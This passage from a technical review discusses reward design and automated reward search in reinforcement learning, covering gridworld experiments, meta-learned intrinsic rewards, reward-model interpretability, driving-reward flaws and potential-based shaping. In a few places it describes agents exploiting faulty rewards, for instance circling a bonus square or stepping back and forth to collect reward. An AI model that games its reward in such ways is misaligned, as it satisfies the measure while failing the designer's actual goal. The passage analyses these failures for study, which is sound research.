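Booth and colleagues used a version of the grid to test whether a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They divided the agent's lifetime into episodes of 200 steps and trained Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 5,196 tables. They repeated this with different discount factors (the constants that shrink later rewards) and learning rates, then compared how the tables ranked.

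They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ was 0.07, so a table that beat another at 0.99 had about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8. Between the two learning rates, τ was 0.11. Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 tables that experts had written. τ was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C.

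Some of this disorder is probably noise, because ten agents per table are too few to rank thousands of similar tables reliably. But the largest differences remained after many more runs. One table gives a reward of 0.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Across 1,000 further runs, its average score was between 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99.

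The winning tables are more surprising than the rankings:

| Reward | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* used directly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winner in Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Winner in Booth and colleagues, discount 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Winner in Booth and colleagues, discount 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
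| One expert's submission | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither of Booth and colleagues' two winners has a thirst penalty. The winner for a discount factor of 0.99 has one value for hungry and one for fed, so it is *F* with the numbers shifted and rescaled. The other winner has two fed values, but by the argument about averages they work like a single value of 0.9, so it too is in effect a shifted and rescaled *F*. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 tables was *F* itself.

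This seems to conflict with the 2009 result, where every table that beat the hunger-only rewards penalised thirst. Two differences between the experiments might explain it. Booth and colleagues' agents had 400,000 steps to learn in, more than five times as many as before, and a longer life should reduce the need for hints. Their list of allowed values also contained no two numbers exactly 0.04 apart, so the search could not have picked the penalty that worked best in 2009. On either explanation, the thirst penalty suited one learner with one length of life, so the winning table is evidence about Q-learning rather than a description of the task.

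### Human designers and automated search

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Most of their faulty rewards failed only when food and water were in opposite corners. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of all submitted rewards made the intended behaviour the best policy.

The expert's table above worked only in the easier case. During the session, the expert said that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would tempt it to stay at the water, but then gave that state a reward of 0.5. The calculation for the thirst penalty gives the same result for this table. The agent receives 0.5 per step for standing at the water, 0.45 more than that for the average meal, and 0.55 less for a step when it is both hungry and thirsty. On the 4-by-4 grid that 18 of the experts used, the walk takes 3 to 9 steps.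 A 3-step trip gains about 3.3 from meals and loses about 1.6 to thirst. A 9-step trip gains about 1.7 and loses about 3.7, so the agent does better to stay and drink.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a designer fits the reward to one particular learner. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried a table that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. The test is harsh because it ignores the algorithm each expert had chosen, so a reward could fail it while working well with that algorithm. Still, it shows that a designer learns little about a reward by trying it with a single learner.

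An automated search would reject a table that kept agents drinking in every layout, just as it would reject the hovering robot's reward. But if it averages over layouts, it could still select a reward that fails only when food and water are far apart, because those layouts contribute little to the average. By the same rough calculation, a well-trained agent on the larger grid eats about four times as often when food and water are 5 steps apart as when they are 16 apart. A designer who cared about every layout could score each reward on its worst one instead, which is a small change to *F* but one the designer would have to think of.

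Overfitting is different, because an automated search is just as prone to it and may make it worse. The experts tried about four rewards each, while Booth and colleagues' search tried thousands. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually find a reward, then hold it fixed while tuning everything else, and suggest that tuning both together could work better. Singh and colleagues had already done a little of this by judging each table at its best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse set. This gives every candidate a fair chance, but it doesn't favour rewards that work with many learners. To favour those, the search would have to average over learners and probably accept a lower score with any one of them.

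Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem (*F*) and once as a setting of the learning algorithm (*R*). This separation is a fair argument for reward search, because when a better algorithm appears, the designer can keep *F* and search again for *R*. With only a hand-tuned dense reward, the designer would have no separate statement of the task to reuse.

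### Rewards that selection leaves loose

Overfitting affects values that make a large difference to the score, while values that make little difference can drift, as the order of the two fed values in the 2009 table may have done. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, saw this drift in a much richer world. Their agents move around a flat, walled space looking for food. Each agent inherits its parent's reward weights with small random changes, then learns from scratch during its life. Selection happens without anyone writing an *F*, because agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

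In the basic version, the reward had one weight for eating and one for physical effort. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs. The effort weight was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect when movement uses energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, so exertion itself earned those agents reward. Kanagawa and Doya guess that the positive weight gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food, though it could make experienced agents waste energy.

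They then added a second kind of food. When it had a fifth of the energy of normal food, its weight ended up anywhere from negative to positive. When it was poisonous and drained the agent's energy, its weight was positive in most runs. The weight for normal food stayed clearly positive throughout. The evolved rewards were therefore an accurate guide to whether normal food was good for the agents, but usually a wrong one for poison.

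Unlike the order of the fed values, the poison weight affected how well agents did, but probably not enough to rule out a taste for poison. The world held at most 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. A normal item gave 1 unit of energy and a poisonous one took away 0.4 or 0.6 (the paper gives both figures). An agent that ate everything in those proportions would still gain at least 0.6 units per item on average, so it could survive a taste for poison. Abundance had a similar effect on the weight for normal food, which rarely grew large in a smaller world where food was much easier to find.

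A designer with a written *F* can score candidates in extra test worlds where a neglected value matters, such as one full of poison, a remedy that wasn't available in these agents' world. Kanagawa and Doya didn't try that, but they did find that changing the environment affected the effort weight, which had been weakly constrained. It came out mostly negative in all five runs when the food moved from corner to corner instead of appearing evenly across the space.

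## A reward learned as a neural network

The winning reward in the 2009 gridworld fits on one line, so a person can find its oddities by reading it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues searched a class of rewards that nobody can read this way. Their reward is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it takes in what the agent has just seen, done and earned, and outputs one number for the agent to learn from. That number can depend on everything that has happened since the agent's first step.

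*F* is much simpler. Each agent starts with a random policy and lives for a fixed number of episodes, and *F* is the task reward it collects over that lifetime, slightly discounted. This lifetime return includes the early episodes, when the agent performs poorly, so it favours rewards that agents learn from quickly. The agent trains only on the network's output, never on the task reward.

### Differentiating through the learning

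Write θ for the policy's parameters and η for the reward network's. The inner step is an ordinary policy-gradient update, which makes an action more likely if high reward followed it:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + \alpha \, G^{\eta} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here α is the learning rate and *G*<sup>η</sup> is the discounted sum of the network's rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Because *G*<sup>η</sup> comes from the network, the updated policy is a differentiable function of η. The search can therefore calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy, and how that would have changed *F*. The result is called a meta-gradient:

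$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ G_t^{\text{life}} \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \right]$$

*J* is the expected lifetime return, and $G_t^{\text{life}}$ is the task reward from step *t* to the end of the lifetime. The middle factor is the effect of the policy's parameters on the probability of the action the agent took, and the last factor is the effect of the reward's parameters, η, on the policy's parameters. The outer step moves η in the direction of this gradient, so the learned reward comes to encourage actions that are followed by high task reward over the rest of the lifetime.

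Zheng, Oh and Singh had used a simpler version in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). It looked only one update ahead, within a single lifetime, and added the learned reward to the task's own reward. Across 15 Atari games and some simulated robots, it improved performance in most cases. For the Atari games, they tried 24 combinations of two settings and plotted the best results but kept the baseline at its standard settings, so some of the improvement there may be luck.

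### What truncation leaves out

The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta_t$ is expensive to compute, because the policy at any moment is the product of every update before it, and a lifetime can contain thousands. Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after *N* = 5 updates. On its own this would hide any task reward that arrives later, so they trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, to predict the rest of the lifetime return from the history τ so far:

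$$G_t^{\text{life}} \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

Here *r* is the task reward at each step and γ is the discount factor.

An action that earns nothing but reveals where the goal is can now get credit, provided $V_\phi$ has learned that this knowledge is valuable.

The value function corrects only part of the error from truncation. A reward also changes the policy's parameters, and that change persists into later updates, but the truncated gradient treats the policy at the start of each window as fixed. The search therefore accounts for how a reward affects behaviour over the next few updates and, through $V_\phi$, for what that behaviour leads to. It misses behaviour that a reward builds up slowly over hundreds of updates.

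In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured the distortion on a toy problem where the outer search tuned an agent's early and late learning rates. Short windows gave systematically wrong gradients, and longer windows usually reduced this bias. Using the whole lifetime and correcting for how earlier policies affect later data removed the bias, but made the estimates noisier by several orders of magnitude. In a gridworld where the search tuned how much the agent explored, the window's length largely determined which solution the search settled on.

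These experiments didn't involve rewards, but the same problem should affect a reward search. The reward it finds may depend partly on a computational shortcut that appears in neither *F* nor the class of rewards. This adds to the shortfall of the search but doesn't make *F* less accurate. Mathematical guarantees are of limited help because they often concern a different problem. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), for example, evaluates the outer objective at the inner problem's optimal solution, as if the agent had finished learning, whereas lifetime return depends on everything that happens before then.

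### What the reward taught

Zheng and colleagues trained a reward network for each of several small gridworlds, using 64 parallel lifetimes and 200,000 updates. They then gave each finished reward to new, randomly initialised agents and averaged the results over 30 runs. They report most results as learning curves.

In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The goal stays in the same place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes, then moves for the next agent. Agents with the learned reward found and exploited the goal more efficiently than agents trained on the task reward, with or without a standard bonus for rarely visited squares. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places only until they found the goal, while the standard bonus kept rewarding exploration afterward.

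Random ABC is a five-by-five room with three objects, A, B and C, and touching any of them ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, A's value is drawn at random from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. A good agent should try A and C once each and then stick with the better one. This earns 0.385 per episode on average, while always going to C earns 0.25. The first visit to A earns zero on average, so a search that evaluated one episode at a time would score it below a visit to C.

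With the learned reward, agents came close to this strategy. The agent's policy has no memory, so it can't carry what the agent found in episode 1 into episode 2. The reward network stores that information and changes what it rewards accordingly.

Key-Box, a harder world with more than 3 billion states, puts the objects in boxes that open only once the agent has picked up a key. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward again came close to the best strategy.

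The last world shows most clearly how far *R* can depart from *F*. A and C are worth 1 and −1, and their values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for going to the object that was still better turned negative. This made the agents less committed to their current choice, so they adapted faster when the swap came. Someone who saw only the reward from those episodes would infer the opposite of what the designer wants. If the same reward trained an agent in a room where the values never swapped, it might still drive the agent away from the better object whenever a swap would have been due.

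Zheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. A reward network given only the current step did much worse than one given the full history. Replacing lifetime return with the return of a single episode hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms.

### How they found out, and what they could have missed

Zheng and colleagues worked all of this out from the rewards the network produced, not from its weights. For Empty Rooms, they coloured each square of the map by the reward it received, in one life where the agent found the goal early and one where it didn't. For Random ABC, they picked a world where A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, then added up the learned reward along a path to each object in the first three episodes. For the swapping world, they plotted the reward next to a measure of how random the policy was.

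These plots are convincing partly because the worlds are so simple that a person already knows the best strategy and can look for it. They also cover very little of what the network can respond to. Even ignoring the agent's route and the objects' exact values, a life of 50 episodes that each end at A, B or C can go in 3<sup>50</sup> ways, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the plots show a handful. B was never worth more than zero in training, so the network may have learned to penalize visits to B whatever B is worth. A made-up history in which B pays 1 would test whether the network stops penalizing those visits, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

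Such gaps matter once conditions change, and this method is meant to produce reusable rewards. Zheng and colleagues tested three kinds of reuse in Random ABC. They reversed the agent's controls so that left meant right and up meant down, added four diagonal moves, and replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. The reward remained useful in each test. They also compared it with two methods that transfer a policy. One of these, RL², beat the learned reward under the original controls, but both did poorly once the controls were reversed.

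Zheng and colleagues describe this as generalising to changed dynamics, which is true in a narrow sense. The tests changed what the agent's actions did, while the room, the objects and their ranges of value stayed the same. The Q-learning result doesn't contradict the poor agreement between learners that Booth and colleagues found, because a reward can help a second learner without being the best one for it.

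### Learning a reward without meta-gradients

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids differentiating through the inner learner. It treats the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives, and trains it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The outer search therefore needs no access to the inner learner's workings and can use any learner. Each outer update also takes less computation, but the training signal is probably noisier.

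The learned reward was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button, with the target's position hidden. Each new agent had only eight attempts, totalling 4,000 steps, to learn. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, while those trained on a sparse success signal learned almost nothing. The learned reward worked equally well on target positions not used in its training. In a separate experiment with ten kinds of training task, success fell considerably on five new kinds. The results for each benchmark come from three training runs of the reward network.

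During the search, the outer objective *F* was built from the hand-written dense rewards. The sparse signal was used only as an input to the reward network and in the final tests. So someone still had to write a dense reward, and any mistake in it would have passed into *F*. The checkability reply assumes that *F* is short and scores outcomes, which was not the case here.

The learned reward is also harder to interpret than Zheng and colleagues'. Its inputs include the probability the agent's policy assigned to its action and the reward network's own previous output. The same arm movement can therefore receive different rewards depending on how likely the agent was to make it.

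### Tools for reading a reward

Researchers have mostly developed tools for interpreting reward networks using networks trained on examples or human judgements, rather than ones trained through an outer search. The networks are similar, so the tools' limits are also informative about rewards found by search.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to reproduce known reward functions. In one gridworld, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal square and 0 otherwise. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, suggested that the network used only the image after the move. If so, it could not compare the agent's new position with where the goal had been. Because an agent on the goal square covers the goal, Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal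 was visible. They confirmed this with handmade images. The network output nearly 1 when the goal was deleted and about 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them.

Michaud and colleagues then trained agents on this faulty reward in a world with two goals, and the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Saliency maps and handmade inputs had revealed the rule but did not show what an agent would do with it. They point out that the result would be very different in a world with an object that deletes goals, because the agent would head straight for that object.

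They argue for reading rewards instead of policies because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. A passenger may be unable to predict a driver's turns but still know that the car is going to the airport. The argument is weaker for a reward like the one in Random ABC, which holds a lesson plan, including which object to try in which episode. There is no particular reason to expect such a plan to be simpler than the policy it teaches.

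More recent work studies reward models, the large networks that score a language model's responses during training. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain in plain words why a reward model prefers one response to another. An explanation passes if adding the feature it names to the worse response raises that response's score, and removing the feature from the better response lowers that one's score. Even after training on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of explanations passed. Yet the same explainers predicted the reward model's preferences with 82% to 92% accuracy, so an explanation can predict a preference well without identifying its cause.

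Looking inside the network has similar problems. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) split a reward model's score into contributions from 64 components, then measured how much replacing each component's activity changed the score. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another, so a component's apparent contribution was a poor guide to the effect of replacing it. The comparison used only three pairs of responses per model, so the exact figures mean little.

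A narrower test checks whether a reward model responds to one feature that should affect its score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changed only the final answer in worked mathematics solutions. When a correct answer was made wrong, a standard reward model lowered the score only 65.0% of the time, while a model designed to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones did so 86.1% of the time. Tests like this can show that a reward model has a specific fault, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

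### Simplifying and comparing rewards

Another approach is to replace a complicated reward with a simpler one that has the same best policies. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) do this by adding hints of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, chosen to make the reward as sparse or smooth as possible. When they disguised a simple gridworld reward with confusing hints, the method recovered something close to the original. Gridworld rewards that a network had learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy even after this processing, probably because they contained real errors.

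Simplifying a searched reward can remove the part that made the search choose it. Jenner and Gleave note that two rewards with the same best policies can differ in how easy they are to learn from, and a reward search often picks *R* because it is easy to learn from.

Distances between rewards have a related weakness. The best known is EPIC, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first cancels out any harmless hints. Write *m*(*x*) for the average reward for taking a random action in state *x* and landing in a random state, and $\bar m$ for the average of *m* over random states. The adjusted reward for going from *s* to *s′* by action *a* is

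$$\tilde R = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma \, m(s') - \gamma \, \bar m$$

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

This is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and harmless hints, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent finds the best policy for reward *B*, its loss as judged by reward *A* is at most

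$$\frac{16 K \lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma} \, D$$

*K* measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies visit, and is at least 1. The guarantee is loose. If *R<sub>A</sub>* is always 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so even with perfect coverage, the bound is uninformative unless *D* is below 1/8.

EPIC's bound on the worst-case loss also applies only to the best policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) showed in *STARC* that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound when other policies are included. Their own family of distances provides both bounds, but these distances depend on how the environment responds to actions, so they must be recalculated for each new environment.

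Measuring a distance also requires a correct reward to compare with, which people usually lack when they learn a reward from human judgements. In a reward search they often have one, because *F* may be a sum of task rewards, but the distance from *R* to *F* is then hard to interpret. The reward that led Sorg's short-lived agent to avoid fish would lie far from *F*, yet it produced the best results on *F*. A large distance may mean that *R* is faulty, or that it differs from *F* in a way that helps a limited learner. EPIC and STARC also both compare rewards for single transitions. Using them on Zheng and colleagues' network would require treating every possible history as a separate state, and those states could not be covered well in practice.

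### Where the opacity comes from

A reward learned by gradients can be readable. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used gradients to learn a reward that is a weighted sum of named events, so it can be read as a short list of events and weights. In a version of the hunger and thirst grid, the events were "eat" and "drink". Their method adjusts the weights until training on *R* would push the policy in nearly the same direction as training on the task reward.

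The gridworld reward network gave reward when no goal was visible because of its training data. The examples came from a world that always had one goal, so they could not distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. A decision tree trained on the same examples might have made the same mistake, but anyone could have read it off the tree, while the network made it hard to see.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that storing a reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree or logical rules, can reduce performance. In Zheng and colleagues' worlds, a reward that ignored history did much worse, but a reward can use history and still be readable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points to reward machines, which write out a reward's logic as a set of states and the events that lead from one to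 another. Five states would be enough for Random ABC: neither object tried, only A tried, only C tried, A better, and C better.

Somebody has to know in advance that A and C are the events that matter in order to build that machine. A network can be trained without that knowledge, which is its main attraction when the input is a camera image and nobody can list the relevant events. When people can list them, using the readable form may not hurt performance. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained with their weighted events learned faster and scored higher than those trained with the comparison methods across five test domains.

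So the relocation argument's third premise is true of these neural network rewards because of the class $\mathcal{R}$ that people chose to search. A designer can instead choose a more legible class and use *F* to measure how much performance is lost, if any.

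## Faulty hand-written rewards and searches that corrected them

A reward can be easy to read and still be badly wrong. Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning mostly write rewards as sums of a few named terms, such as speed, collisions and distance from the centre of the lane. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications in this field and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote the rewards. They proposed eight checks, of which failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault and failing any of the last four is only a warning.

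| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate only a reasonable risk of crashing? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Does it contain a loophole that agents learn? | One mild case, none catastrophic |
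| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by watching agents learn? | All 8 who described their process did |
| Does the publication describe the task completely? | 9 of 10 did not |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for two trips. In one, the car drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. (One of the ten tasks had no possible collisions, which leaves nine. One of the nine was a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

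The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car is therefore no more than the points for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a trip that ends in a crash about halfway earns 501 points, while staying parked earns 0. An agent trained on this reward still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the trip and the agent loses the 500 or so points it could have earned on the rest of the route. Such faults may be easy to miss because the reward still ranks good driving above bad driving.

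### What crash rate would the reward tolerate?

Two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before each reward rated driving no better than staying put. One of the two was for turning across a junction. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful turn covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a car which never moves runs into a 20-second time limit. The totals are then:

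- crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- never moving: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If a share *p* of attempts succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and waiting score equally when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

Driving therefore scores better than waiting if the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six. At that rate, the car completes 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash, so it travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 ≈ 111 metres per crash.

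The other reward was stricter, with a break-even point of 1.02 kilometres per crash. According to Knox and colleagues, that crash rate is still 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whom they take to crash 37 times as often as sober ones. These ratios imply roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenagers and 75,000 for the sober ones. The junction reward's break-even crash rate is about 18,000 times that of the drunk teenagers. The comparison is rough, because junctions are more dangerous than the average stretch of road and the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap this large.

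With a collision penalty of *C*, the same equation gives a break-even point of (*C* − 0.9)/1.8 safe crossings per crash. The penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to match the drunk teenagers, and nearly 7 million to match the sober ones. An agent that crashes constantly at the start of training might learn from such a penalty only to never enter the junction.

Knox and colleagues reply to this objection that the true reward should reflect how much risk is acceptable in the real world, and that designers can help the learner separately, for example with a collision penalty that starts small and grows to its true size as the driving improves. In the terms used here, *F* should contain the real penalty, and *R* can contain whatever helps the agent learn.

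That division supports the checkability reply, but *F* also has to be measured. Faust and colleagues scored each agent on 50 test runs. A car that crashed once in every 1,000 crossings would be thousands of times more dangerous than a sober teenage driver, but it would complete all 50 runs without a crash about 95% of the time. It would therefore usually get a perfect safety score, even if *F* had exactly the right penalty.

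### Tuning by eye

Eight of the ten groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. But watching a car learn does not show the designer that a policy could crash in every sixth attempt and still score acceptably. A reward tuned this way may also suit only the learner and the length of training that the designer used, as in the gridworld study by Booth and colleagues.

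Knox and colleagues approve of trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune hints that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when they learn something about what they want by observing an agent's behaviour. None of the eight detailed publications that used hints kept them separate from the true reward.

Writing an *F* for driving is also hard, as Knox and colleagues found when they tried to define a few of its terms. If one term is the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Official measures such as miles per collision cover only two of the eight considerations that Knox and colleagues list. The researchers suggest converting everything to money, using figures such as the $11.6 million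 that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life.

So a short *F* for driving is probably wrong, as critics of reward search would expect. But people found the fault in the progress term by comparing two taxi services, which requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning and no training runs. Finding the fault in the junction reward required estimating how many small penalties build up over a trip. In this case, objectives about outcomes do have the advantage their defenders claim.

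### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who trusts a sparse reward can add dense hints to it without changing which policy is best, by using the method of Ng, Harada and Russell, called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that rates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

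where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of *T* steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the bonuses total −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) on every route. They then shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, which Ng and his colleagues also proved: without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus for moving between states has this guarantee, apart from rescaling the reward.

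The guarantee does not cover training that stops episodes after a fixed number of steps. The term γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>T</sub>*) then depends on the agent's final state, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. The potential was the negative of the remaining distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Stepping into lava ends the episode, which raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying and reaching the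 goal bring the same total bonus, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled lava deaths early in training, and agents learned no faster than without the bonus. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded each step toward the goal without penalizing steps away from it. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. They calculated that an agent could earn about as much reward by stepping back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal.

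Safe hints may also help less than designers hope. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for Q-learning, adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad.

### An outer loop that decides which hints to use

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let designers give hints of any form and use a search to find out whether the hints help. The designer supplies a task reward that they trust and a hint reward that may be wrong. The agent trains on

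$$R(s,a) = f(s,a) + w_1(s)\,r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + w_2(s)\,r_{\text{hint}}(s,a)$$

where the search adjusts the function *f* and both weights. *F* is the return under the task reward alone, minus a small penalty on the discount factor used in training. A low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, and a short-sighted agent does well only if the reward immediately tells it which action is better. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give prompt guidance, and discourages the search from simply throwing away useful hints.

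Like Zheng and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues use gradients to improve the reward, but they avoid tracing its effect through a few recent updates. They assume that the agent has finished learning, at which point its average update is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy has to shift until the average update is zero again, and that condition determines the shift:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -H^{-1}A$$

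θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward function's. *A* is the effect of the reward on the update, and *H* is the effect of the policy on it. The calculation doesn't require a record of the training history, but it is accurate only if learning has nearly converged.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, and MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The good hints rewarded the agent for copying a policy known to work. The misleading hints in CartPole rewarded it for copying a bad policy, and the partly helpful hints in MountainCar rewarded speed.

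| How the hints entered the reward | CartPole, good | CartPole, misleading | MountainCar, good | MountainCar, partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the outer loop | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Converted to potential form | 8.98 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With misleading hints, the agent that received them directly dropped the pole after about nine steps, while the outer loop's agent lasted only 12 fewer steps than it did with good hints. When the hints were good, though, adding them directly worked slightly better than searching. The table has no row for the task reward alone. CartPole's own reward is already dense, with a point for every step the pole stays up, so ignoring the hints might have worked just as well.

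The results for the potential form look strange because these hints depend on the agent's action, and the guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state. If an agent copies the good policy twice in a row, the converted bonus is γ − 1 times the hint, which is slightly negative, so the conversion penalises the behaviour the hint was meant to reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites earlier work in which such a conversion changed the best policy.

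In a gridworld, the task reward was 100 for reaching the goal, and the hint was 50 for entering the central square. Adding the two directly can lead an agent to circle around the centre. The outer loop learned to penalise entering the centre, as a designer might after watching the agent circle.

All of this relies on the task reward being right. Gupta and colleagues define a misspecified hint as one that changes the best policy *as judged by the task reward*, so a hint can never correct the task reward. In their experiment with a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the task reward was forward movement and the hint was a penalty for the force that the runner's joints use. When they made the penalty four times as large, only agents trained with an outer loop still made progress. That is a success if the penalty was there to help learning. But if the designer wanted to protect the motors, the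 search could override that concern because *F* didn't include it. Before using such a method, a designer has to decide which terms are hints and which are goals.

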